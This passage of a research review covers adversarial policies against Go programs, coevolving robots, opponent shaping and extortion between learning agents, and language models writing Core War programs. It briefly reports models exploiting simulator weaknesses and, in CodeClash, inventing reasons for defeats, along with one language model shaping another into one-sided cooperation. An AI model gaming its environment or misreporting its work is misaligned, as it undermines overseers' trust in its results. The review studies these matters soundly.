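For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is robust. In three of the nine repair rounds, the new adversaries did badly against victims using 16 or more visits, so the repairs could have seemed successful. The final adversary later beat all three of those victims, even when they used large searches. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these victims had been no more robust than the others, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

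A win rate also means little without knowing how much computation the attacker used. An attacker with enough computation to repeat the victim's whole training can expect to win about half the games by producing an equally good player. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure how much computation an attacker needs and how quickly the victim improves when it searches more. Their third standard is that the victim should make no losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. None of the defended programs met this standard, because amateurs can counter these attacks almost every time.

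An adversary has one more limitation as a test. According to Wu, each one tends to settle on the first one or two weaknesses that work and ignore the rest. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a search that collects many different failures instead. The method, MADRID, looks for situations in simulated football that a trained team called TiZero handles badly. It divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's position and works as follows:

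1. Take a stored situation and change it slightly, for example by moving players or the ball.
2. Let TiZero and a reference policy each play on from there.
3. Estimate the regret, which is how much better the reference policy does.
4. Store the new situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its cell.

The store keeps separate entries for each cell and each reference policy, so one severe weakness can't displace all the others. In one of the failures it found, TiZero's attack failed because of the offside rule. The method misses any mistake that every reference policy also makes, because such a mistake produces no regret. The search also sets up each situation directly, so a failure it finds might seldom arise in a real match, whereas an adversarial policy has to cause the victim's mistake through legal play.

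## Agents that adjust to the opponent during play

A frozen Go program loses to the same ring attack game after game, because nothing that happens in one game affects how it plays the next. An agent that adjusted to its opponent might stop losing after a while.

Three separate abilities could help an agent against an unfamiliar opponent. It can have one strategy that works against many opponents, which is the aim of most of the training methods so far. It can have several strategies and recognise which one suits its current opponent. Or it can anticipate how the opponent will learn, and choose actions that steer that learning to its own advantage.

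### One general strategy or several special ones

Nolfi and Floreano called an individual "full-general" if it can beat a whole set of opponents with a single strategy, and "plastic-general" if it beats the same set by choosing among several specialised strategies. They thought a full-general individual would do better where one exists, because its strategy works from the start. A plastic-general individual has to identify its opponent, and needs a way to select among its strategies as well as the strategies themselves.

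But a specialist can outscore a generalist against the opponent it specialises in. In the two-strategy game, the all-round predator A3 scores 0.6 against either kind of prey. A predator that recognised the prey and then played A1 or A2 to match would score 0.8. Even if it averaged only 0.5 while it was still identifying the prey, it would outscore A3 overall as long as identification took up less than two thirds of the contests.

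Nolfi and Floreano hypothesised that cycling should favour plastic-general individuals, which can change strategy during their lifetimes. Cycling rewards lineages that can switch between specialised strategies through a few mutations, so after many cycles their members should be only a small change away from several useful strategies. A robot that could make this change during its own lifetime would have a large advantage, because it would not have to wait for the next generation. The robots in Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 paper could not do this.

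### Noise for the prey, learning for the predators

Floreano and Nolfi, in *Adaptive Behavior in Competing Co-Evolving Species*, had already tried robots that could adjust to the opponent during play. The simulated arena was the same, and again only the predator had a camera. Five bits in a robot's genetic string encoded each connection in its network. The first bit always set whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and the experimenters varied what the other four meant.

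| Type of network | What the other four bits set | What changes during life | Predators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Strength of the connection | Nothing | 16.67 |
| Noisy | Strength (two bits) and amount of noise (two bits) | Each connection gets a new random disturbance at every time step | 11.66 |
| Learning | Learning rule (two bits) and learning rate (two bits) | Connections start at random strengths and change with the robot's activity | 72 |

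The learning rules were Hebbian, meaning that they strengthened or weakened a connection depending on the activity of the units at its two ends. One rule, for instance, strengthened a connection whenever both units were active. A learning robot inherited the signs, learning rules and learning rates of its connections, but not their strengths.

The last column is the number of generations in which predators had the higher score minus the number in which prey did, averaged over six runs of 100 generations. It could range from −100 to 100. The standard errors were large, at 38 for fixed networks, 32.5 for noisy ones and 15.39 for learning ones. Fixed and noisy networks did not differ significantly, but learning gave the predators a clear advantage. Their lead of 72 means they were ahead in about 86 of every 100 generations.

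In the noisy condition, prey networks had more noise than predator networks in five of the six runs. The prey swerved unpredictably but still mostly avoided the walls, while the predators kept their noise low enough to hold the prey in view. The prey therefore had a built-in source of randomness, which the earlier robots lacked. However, comparing the two species doesn't establish that selection increased the noise in the prey. Floreano and Nolfi describe the prey as not improving much on their random starting networks, so the predators may have lost their noise while the prey kept theirs.

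Learning helped the predators steer. Predators with fixed networks tended to track prey well only when turning in one direction, because tracking in both directions required precise strengths for all the connections from the camera. When a learning predator saw the prey, whichever connections were active grew stronger, so the predator could turn equally well either way. One predator turned three times to follow a circling prey while these connections strengthened, and on the fourth turn it drove straight at the prey.

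The prey benefited much less from learning. Their connections strengthened near walls, which made them faster there, but the changes faded and the prey had to develop suitable strengths again and again. This worked for avoiding walls but was too slow for avoiding a predator.

The predators' lead could also have arisen because learning made the prey worse. Floreano and Nolfi therefore tested learning predators from one run against prey with fixed networks from another. The learning predators led by 42, whereas the fixed predators that had evolved alongside those prey trailed by 12. This is good evidence that learning improved the predators, since they had not evolved against these prey. However, the test used only one run of each kind. There was also no test of learning prey against fixed predators, so learning may have harmed the prey as well.

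In a later experiment, Floreano and colleagues added a sixth bit that let each connection be either noisy or learning. Predators consistently evolved learning connections. Prey alternated between the two kinds and lost almost every contest with either. Unpredictable movement had been enough to hold off noisy predators, but apparently not predators that could learn.

The robot experiments only partly support the idea of plastic-general individuals. Floreano and colleagues point out that a learning predator could switch between chasing to the left and chasing to the right, which would otherwise have taken generations. This is a much smaller change than switching between chasing and ambushing. They also found that scores swung less when robots could change during life, and concluded that lifetime changes had replaced some of the genetic ones. For learning networks, part of this reduction has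 a simpler explanation, which is that scores have less room to swing when one side nearly always wins.

### A poker player that reads earlier hands

Poker is a better test of whether an agent can recognise its opponent, because two players meet over many hands and have time to reveal their habits. In two-player poker, a Nash equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided the players alternate positions. But it does not adapt to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. The strongest poker programs have mostly been designed for this kind of safety and have treated each hand as a new encounter.

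Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained an agent that also reads the record of all earlier hands against the same opponent. One part of its network condenses each completed hand into a short summary, and another combines the summaries into a description of the session so far. Separate parts process the cards and bets of the current hand. The agent learned by PPO against three pools of opponents:

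- **League:** its own past versions with the highest Elo ratings, which taught it to play soundly.
- **Flawed players:** hand-written opponents with an obvious weakness, such as a "maniac" that raises 95 per cent of the time and a "folder" that gives up 95 per cent of the time.
- **Long-tail buffer:** a wider selection of its own past versions, with whatever weaknesses they happened to have. These opponents could read the earlier hands too.

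Murgoci and colleagues tested it in two simplified games. Kuhn poker has three cards and a single round of betting, and Leduc Hold'em has six cards and two rounds. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of stakes. In the "history hidden" column, the same trained agent played without seeing the earlier hands. The last column shows what a best response to each opponent would win, averaged over the opponents.

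| Game and opponents | Equilibrium player | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, flawed players from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new flawed players | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, flawed players from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new flawed players | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, reading the history doubled the agent's winnings. It helped at least as much against new opponents as against familiar ones, so the agent had not just memorised the players it trained with. In Kuhn poker, the agent won close to the maximum against familiar opponents but only about half the maximum against new ones.

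None of the flawed players learned anything. Only one changed its style, and it did so on a fixed schedule, alternating between maniac and folder every 50 hands. Recognising a stable habit is easier than adjusting to an opponent that responds.

It is also unclear whether AlphaExploitem became easier to exploit. Murgoci and colleagues concluded that it had kept its basic strength, based on a Leduc test in which it came close to breaking even against a fixed equilibrium player. However, an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses. In rock, paper, scissors, somebody who always plays rock breaks even against a player who mixes all three moves equally, but loses every game to someone who always plays paper. Measuring AlphaExploitem's exploitability would require training an adversary against it, as researchers did with the Go programs. Such an adversary could also fake a weakness for a number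 of hands and then profit from the agent's response, a tactic that would be pointless against a frozen Go program.

### The price of exploiting an opponent

The two-strategy game shows what an agent risks when it tries to exploit its opponent. Suppose the predators have observed the prey playing B1 three quarters of the time. A1 is the better response, but the more often the predators use it, the more they lose if the prey switch to B2.

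| How often predators play A1 | Score if the prey keep their habit | Score if the prey switch to B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.575 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.2 |

Playing A1 all the time gains 0.15 if the prey keep their habit and loses 0.3 if they switch, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a switch is below one third. With a weaker habit, the gain would be smaller and the possible loss the same, so the predators would need to be more confident that the prey won't switch. An agent that can't estimate the chance of a switch can instead choose the lowest score it would accept in the worst case. If that is 0.35, it should play A1 no more than 75 per cent of the time.

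Choosing how quickly to adjust involves a similar trade-off. An agent that responds after a few observations exploits a real weakness sooner but is easier to mislead. Waiting for more observations reduces this risk, but the match may end before the agent can exploit the weakness.

AlphaExploitem learned how far to depart from equilibrium play from its training opponents. Flawed players rewarded it for departing, but strong league members could punish it for doing so. The mix of training opponents is therefore an assumption about which opponents the agent will meet later. If those opponents punish mistakes more often than the training opponents did, the agent will probably take too many risks.

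### Steering what the opponent learns

The agents described so far take the opponent's behavior as given and respond to it. In opponent shaping, the agent accounts for how its own behavior affects what the opponent learns next. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning with a method called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, each of which depends on both sets of parameters. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own return. If agent 2 learns this way with step size η, its next step is

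Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. This step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence it. LOLA therefore has agent 1 maximise its return after agent 2's step. For a small step, that return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Foerster and colleagues inserted the formula for Δθ₂ and differentiated with respect to θ₁. They ignored the way that ∇₂V₁ itself depends on θ₁, because they wanted to concentrate on the direction of the opponent's learning. With step size δ for agent 1, the result is

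Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's behavior by how much agent 1 can influence that change.

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting is always better in a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

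In a repeated game, suppose that agent 2 cooperates with probability b in every round. Agent 1 repays cooperation with cooperation in the next round with probability r, and always defects after a defection. Their average returns per round are

V₁ = −2 + (2 − r)b

V₂ = −2 + (2r − 1)b.

When r is 0.6 and b is 0.5, the gradient of V₁ with respect to r is −b, or −0.5, because reciprocating cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff and brings no immediate benefit. A naive agent 1 therefore lowers r. Once r falls below 0.5, agent 2 no longer benefits from cooperating either, and both agents drift towards mutual defection.

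LOLA adds the second term. The gradient of V₁ with respect to b is 2 − r, or 1.4, and the mixed derivative of V₂ is 2. With η at 0.3, the extra term is 0.3 × 1.4 × 2 = 0.84, which changes the total gradient from −0.5 to 0.34. If δ is 0.1, the naive update takes r from 0.6 to 0.55, while LOLA takes it to 0.634. Agent 1 repays cooperation more often because this teaches agent 2 to cooperate.

Both agents' updates are zero when r is 0.5 and b is 0.9. At that point, agent 1 gets −0.65 per round, while agent 2 gets −2, the same as it would get under mutual defection. Game theorists call this extortion, because agent 1 cooperates just often enough to keep agent 2 cooperating and gets all the benefit of that cooperation.

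Foerster and colleagues let both agents respond to all four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and in 81 per cent of 50 runs learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent gained more, averaging −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54.

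If LOLA can exploit a naive learner, a more sophisticated method might exploit LOLA, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested an agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA. It scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 a second LOLA agent scored under the same conditions. They took this as encouraging but left open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching more broadly than small gradient steps allow.

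### Shaping with less information

LOLA requires the opponent's parameters, returns and learning rule, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the opponent's actions. They used a game in which two agents collect coloured coins, and each agent is harmed when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents given each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for agents that estimated them.

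LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, since each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. The paper proposes update rules that are consistent with each other.

Another approach, model-free opponent shaping, uses a long series of games in which the opponent keeps learning from one game to the next. It treats the whole series as a single game and trains the shaper on its total reward. This avoids differentiating through the opponent's learning and lets the shaper plan many of the opponent's updates ahead, whereas LOLA considers only the next one.

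A third method, Advantage Alignment, changes only the advantage that an ordinary algorithm such as PPO uses. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, which for two agents is

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × (sum over earlier steps k of γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)) × A₂(t).

Here γ discounts older steps and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum is positive if things have recently gone well for agent 1. Suppose the sum is 2, βγ is 0.5, and an action has an advantage of −0.3 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. The adjusted advantage is −0.3 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so agent 1 learns to help agent 2 in this way. If the sum were −2, the adjusted advantage would be −0.8 and agent 1 would learn not to.

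Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a network learn the rule for updating an agent's policy. After each match, the network changes the policy based on both players' actions and the agent's own rewards. They trained it over series of 100 matches, mostly against copies of itself and naive learners. Once trained, it needs no access to the opponent's parameters or rewards, yet it had the highest average score in a tournament across five games, which included methods with such access. It also came first when each method played itself. That result is less surprising because, in training against copies of itself, the network was rewarded for the average of both players' returns, which directly rewards cooperation.

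Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that agents can learn to shape one another without any special method. They trained small sequence models on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, half the time against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced, and they ended up cooperating. When the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, or left out the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

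To explain this, Weis and colleagues trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to adjust to each opponent during a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it exploited the frozen agent's readiness to adjust and pushed it into one-sided cooperation. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

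This also matters for the plastic-general ideal, because an agent that adjusts to its opponent during play gives that opponent a way to control it, even if the agent's weights never change.

### Language models as shapers and victims

Language models trained in the ordinary way have the same problem as naive learners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on several social dilemmas always ended up with the payoffs of greedy play. The paper uses Advantage Alignment to try to correct this.

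*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape how another learned. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each chose its moves by producing a single word or letter. One player, the naive learner, updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated its weights only after five episodes, and it saw a running count of all earlier outcomes.

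| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep the naive learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. The naive learner ended up with much less than mutual defection would have given it. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing the same risky option, shaping helped both equally. The results held for opponents with different starting habits, but the models were small and could not exchange messages. Verbal negotiation or deception might change the outcome considerably.

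### Why zero-sum games leave less to gain

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a shaper has no cooperation to teach. An opponent that plays its equilibrium strategy also can't do worse than the value of the game, whatever the shaper does. Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament between LOLA and other learning algorithms. LOLA came first in the prisoner's dilemma but only near the middle in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

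Shaping can still make training more stable. In the predator and prey game, let x and y again measure how far each side is from the equal mix. If both sides use LOLA with all step sizes at 0.1, the updates become

x → (1 − 0.0144)x + 0.12y

y → (1 − 0.0144)y − 0.12x.

Each step multiplies x² + y² by about 0.986, whereas an ordinary gradient step of the same size multiplies it by 1.014. The extra term pulls both sides towards the equal mix, much as regularisation did in Ataraxos. The intuitive reason, Foerster and colleagues suggest, is that moving further from the equilibrium may bring an immediate gain but makes an agent easier to exploit after the opponent's next step. In matching pennies, LOLA agents learned the equilibrium in 98.8 per cent of runs, compared with none for naive learners.

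Garcia Segura and colleagues showed with matching pennies that a shaper can also win a zero-sum game by a wide margin if its opponent learns badly. The shaper won when the two coins matched, and it won with two heads as often as with two tails. The naive learner was therefore playing heads about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but in an order that the shaper could predict. If the learner had chosen at random in each round, the shaper would have averaged zero.

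## Programs written by language models that fight in Core War

Most of the agents described so far were neural networks, and training improved them by changing their weights. A language model can instead write an agent as ordinary code. The model takes no part in the contest, and selection acts on the program's text.

Core War, a programming game from 1984, suits such experiments well. Battles take place on a simulated computer with its own language, so the programs can't do harm outside it. Hobbyists have also published hundreds of competing programs, called warriors, which researchers can use as opponents that were not produced by a search.

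### How a battle works

The warriors share one circular memory, typically with 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The simulator places the warriors at random positions and then executes one instruction from each in turn. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. The standard weapon is the DAT instruction, which ends any process that tries to execute it. A warrior can start more processes, or threads, and survives until it has lost all its processes. Some warriors scatter DAT instructions across the memory, some keep copying themselves to new places, and others search for the opponent before they attack.

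Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write warriors for battles of up to 80,000 steps. With N warriors and T steps, a warrior's score is

score = Σ (N / T) × (1 / number of warriors alive),

summed over the steps at which it is alive. In a duel, a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 and the opponent gets 0.5. If both survive to the end, they get 1 each. A warrior that loses late therefore scores more than one that loses early.

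### One new champion per round

The search starts from a single warrior, written by a person in the main experiments. Each round then works like this:

1. Fill a store with the champions of earlier rounds.
2. Pick a stored warrior at random and have the language model GPT-4.1 mini modify it.
3. Let the new warrior fight all the earlier champions at once, and average its score over 20 random placements.
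4. Record how many threads it started and how much of the memory it used. These two numbers assign it to a cell in a grid.
5. Keep it if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the warrior already there.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times. The best warrior becomes the new champion and joins the opponents for the next round.

The grid comes from MAP-Elites, a method that is also the basis of the search for TiZero's football mistakes. A warrior competes for a place in the grid only with warriors that behave similarly, so a mediocre design with an unusual number of threads can survive long enough to lead to a better one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, scores within each round fell significantly, especially in later rounds.

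All the warriors fight at the same time, so a new champion has to do well against the group but may still lose to one of its predecessors one-on-one. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* describes a related system for Checkers that follows PSRO more closely. In each round, a language model writes a program to play against a Nash equilibrium mixture of the earlier programs.

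### Against warriors the search never met

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of 1,000 modifications against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these warriors, 96.3 per cent lost to or drew with at least one of the resulting programs. But the average program beat or drew with only 27.9 per cent of them, because it had overfitted to the opponent it evolved against. A program the model wrote without evolution beat just 1.7 per cent.

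They then did 96 longer runs, each starting from a different human warrior. Judging by the number of saved grids, each run had 20 rounds. They had the champions duel 317 human-written warriors, and defined a champion's generality as the share it beat or drew with. On average, generality rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80.1 per cent of the human warriors and drew with another 4.4 per cent.

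This is good evidence of global progress because the human warriors do not descend from the run's champions and, apart from the one that started each run, took no part in selection. Sakana AI's announcement, *Digital Red Queen*, presents this as a way to get robust programs without training directly on the test opponents.

It is less clear that the changing opponents caused the progress. Each round added more search, starting from the champions of earlier rounds, so a late champion had gone through far more modifications than a single-round specialist. Kumar and colleagues did not report a run that used the same total amount of search against one fixed opponent. The longer runs could also build on the code of the human-written warrior they started from, which the single-round runs could not.

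### Fewer circles, and programs that grow alike

Kumar and colleagues varied how many earlier champions a new warrior had to face. They looked for intransitivity by counting sets of three champions that beat one another in a circle. Making new warriors face the last ten champions instead of only the latest one reduced the number of such sets by 77 per cent.

This result agrees with the earlier finding that archives reduce cycling, but the measure is slightly different. Nolfi and Floreano recorded when their robots gave up a strategy and when they returned to it. Three champions can beat each other in a circle without the search returning to an old strategy. More draws would also reduce the count of circles, since each circle needs three wins.

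The archive of past champions reduced the circles, but champions could become more general without it. Generality rose with every history length tested, including when each new warrior faced only the latest champion.

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues measured a champion's behavior by its scores against the 317 human warriors, and these scores differed less and less between runs. The champions' code did not converge. Its text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for similar texts, varied as much between runs at the end as at the start. The researchers compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits by different genetic routes. The convergence in behavior was weak and visible only across many runs, and at the observed rate full convergence would take an exponential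 number of rounds.

Warriors with similar scores can still use different tactics. Any two warriors that beat every opponent would have nearly the same results however they fought, so scores should converge somewhat just because the champions improve. The 96 runs were also not fully independent, because the same language model wrote the changes in all of them. If it tends to write one kind of warrior, the runs could converge on that kind for that reason. Repeating the experiment with a different model or with random changes would help to separate the model's influence from the game's.

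### What the language model contributes

In the robot experiments, mutation flipped bits or nudged weights without any information about what they did. Here the changes came from GPT-4.1 mini, a language model with some knowledge of programming. Its prompt contained a short Redcode manual, some example programs, the warrior's code and an instruction to improve the warrior's performance, but no battle results. Feedback came only through selection, and the model's weights never changed.

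This prior knowledge matters because most random changes to a program make it useless. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that a language model can speed up a search through such changes by orders of magnitude, though they did not measure the difference in Core War. The model's knowledge also has drawbacks, as some of its programs exploited weaknesses in the simulator, for example by generating extremely large numbers, and the researchers had to modify the simulator to handle them.

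Programs are also easier to inspect than networks. The code of one evolved warrior shows that it both copies itself and scatters DAT instructions, although the language model's comments in the code are not always accurate. A linear model using an embedding of the code explained 46 per cent of the variation in generality, without running a battle.

A comparison with *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of the programs' improvement comes from selection among many candidates. In *CodeClash*, language models competed in Core War and five other programming games, revising their own code between rounds. Each model read the logs of earlier battles and decided what to change. Even the best of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss, compared with 71 per cent of rounds overall. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a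 model is more likely to lose a round when its opponent is strong. But the researchers also found that models often invented reasons for a defeat or failed to check whether their changes helped.

Yang and colleagues also had models climb a ladder of 264 human-written warriors, revising their code until they beat one opponent and then moving on to the next.

| Model | Core War rating in matches between models | Highest place on the ladder, out of 264 |
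|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models but climbed the furthest up the ladder of human opponents, while the highest-rated model stopped at 205. The two tests also differ in other ways, since the human opponents never change their code and the ladder result is the best of five attempts. Even so, a model's rating against the other models was a poor guide to its success against human opponents in this case.

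### Adding champions to the test

Core War experiments with a single fixed opponent produced specialists. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and changing sets of opponents in a different game, capture the flag between two teams of three simulated boats. They began evolving code after their reinforcement learning policies failed to beat handwritten strategies. The programs were 500 to 1,700 lines long, and a language model rewrote them over 400 iterations.

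Their system, FAMOU, scores each candidate by its weighted average result against a pool of opponents. Li and colleagues changed this scoring in three ways:

- **Co-evolving evaluator:** Each new champion joins the pool with a high weight.
- **Weakness pressure:** The opponent that the champion does worst against counts double. With five equally weighted opponents, its weight goes from 0.2 to 0.4, and the other four drop to 0.15 each.
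- **Deep evaluation:** Promising candidates play 20 games against each opponent instead of three. Rankings based on three games had almost no relation to those based on longer tests.

The term "co-evolving evaluator" overstates what is essentially an archive combined with some handwritten opponents. The champions do not change once they join the pool, so no second population evolves to defeat the candidates.

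Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which kept the original opponents throughout. The final programs played five opponents from training and five that the search had never used. Each row shows average win rates over three runs.

| System | Language model | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
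| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against training opponents but won little more than half as often as FAMOU against new ones. Choosing a system by its results against training opponents alone would therefore have favored ShinkaEvolve, despite its worse results against new opponents. A FAMOU program also came first in the hardware round-robin and third in the simulated part of an international competition, where it faced strategies from outside the research group.

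These results show that FAMOU's programs were more general, but not that the changing opponents were the cause. All systems had the same number of iterations, but FAMOU's extra games gave it more computation, and the systems also differed in other ways. Li and colleagues therefore removed the three changes one at a time, using Gemini, and measured a score weighted 70 per cent on win rate and 30 per cent on winning margin.

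| Version of FAMOU | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.521 |
| Without champions in the pool | 0.450 |
| Without weakness pressure | 0.424 |
| Without deep evaluation | 0.385 |
| Without all three | 0.432 |

Removing the champions lowered the score by 0.071, but the drop was not statistically significant, and each version was run only once. The drop was also smaller than the standard deviation of 0.108 between the complete system's runs with the same language model in the main experiment. Removing deep evaluation caused the largest drop, so reliable scoring may have mattered more than the choice of opponents. The version without any of the three changes still scored far above OpenEvolve's average of 0.257 with the same language model, so much of FAMOU's lead over OpenEvolve seems to come from other parts of the system.

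Some researchers want to apply the same principle to AI agents that improve themselves. Such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it", Alex Iacob argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Iacob's team has built a system, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent. An outside test is even more important there than in Core War, because the game's rules for winning stay fixed, while an evolving evaluator may change what counts as good work.

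### Keeping many strategies on both sides

Each Core War round keeps a varied grid of programs but passes on only one champion. Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME) passes on a set of strategies for each side. Anne and colleagues used it to evolve small neural networks, but it could in principle evolve programs too.

In each generation, one side evolves against 50 fixed opponents. The algorithm keeps a separate MAP-Elites store of up to 20 different strategies for each opponent, then selects 50 of the roughly 1,000 candidates as opponents for the other side. The original version uses an image model to group candidates whose games look similar, and takes the best of each group. Anne and colleagues suspected this was a mistake, because an agent's behavior depends on its opponent.

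Their best alternative starts with a tournament in which each of the 1,000 candidates plays all 50 earlier opponents. A smaller example has only three opponents, X, Y and Z, and three candidate cats.

| Candidate | Score against X | Score against Y | Score against Z | Opponents from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | X, Y, Z |
| Cat 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | X, Y, Z |
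| Cat 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Z, Y, X |

Cats 1 and 2 do well against the same mice and struggle against the same mice, so they fall into the same group, and only the better one, cat 1, advances. Cat 3 poses a different challenge and also advances. Another version treats the result against each opponent as a separate goal and picks candidates from the Pareto-optimal set.

Anne and colleagues ran four methods (both versions, the original method and a random choice) 20 times each on Pong, a game with one cat and one mouse, and a game with two pursuers and two evaders. The methods without a tournament got extra search to make up for the computation a tournament uses. For the final comparison, the strategies from every method and every run played one another, so almost all the opponents came from independent runs. This cross-test was thorough, but it included no opponents from outside the four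 methods.

The evaluation used six measures, because a set of strategies can be good in several ways. Three rate the set's best single member by its win rate, its Elo ranking and its worst result against any opponent. The fourth counts how many kinds of challenge the set covers. The fifth, "expertise", measures whether the set contains, for every opponent, a strategy that does well against it. The sixth is the smallest number of opponents needed to beat every member of the set at least once.

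For the cats, the tournament's benefit is clearest in the expertise scores. A score above 0.5 means that the cat caught the mouse. With grouping by tournament results, the set had a median expertise of 0.81, so even against the most difficult mouse, one of the cats made a fairly quick catch. With the original method, the median was 0.47, so at least one mouse escaped every cat. Even with tournament grouping, the most robust cat had a worst score of only 0.40, so no single cat caught every mouse.

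Such a set would suit Nolfi and Floreano's plastic-general individuals, but expertise leaves out the cost of identifying the opponent.

The original method was not significantly better than choosing at random, and a set that covered more kinds of challenge did not reliably contain better answers. Three well-chosen opponents were typically enough to defeat every member of even the best sets. Anne and colleagues concluded that these games, at least with such small networks, do not offer an open-ended supply of winning strategies.

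### Why coevolved teams may score lower

Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) also did not test their evolved teams against outside opponents in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*. They evolved teams of attackers and defenders in a simulated computer network. Teams earned higher and steadier rewards when they evolved against a fixed opponent than when both sides evolved.

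The lower rewards are not an argument against coevolution, because a team has a harder task when its opponents evolve. The fixed attackers were also easy to beat, since even some randomly generated defenders achieved the maximum reward against them. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the finished teams on new opponents, so the rewards can't show which teams were better.

They also tried a language model as the source of mutations, with mixed results. When only the attackers evolved, language-model mutations led to lower rewards than random ones. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. At first, the model inserted functions that did not exist. When the prompt included the rules of the programming language, the model wrote better code but changed little more than variable values. When the researchers asked it to expand the code, it began to make structural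 changes, such as adding conditions, but the programs still did nothing sensible. They got sensible mutations only after telling the model to consider itself a cybersecurity expert.

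## Language models trained as attacker and defender

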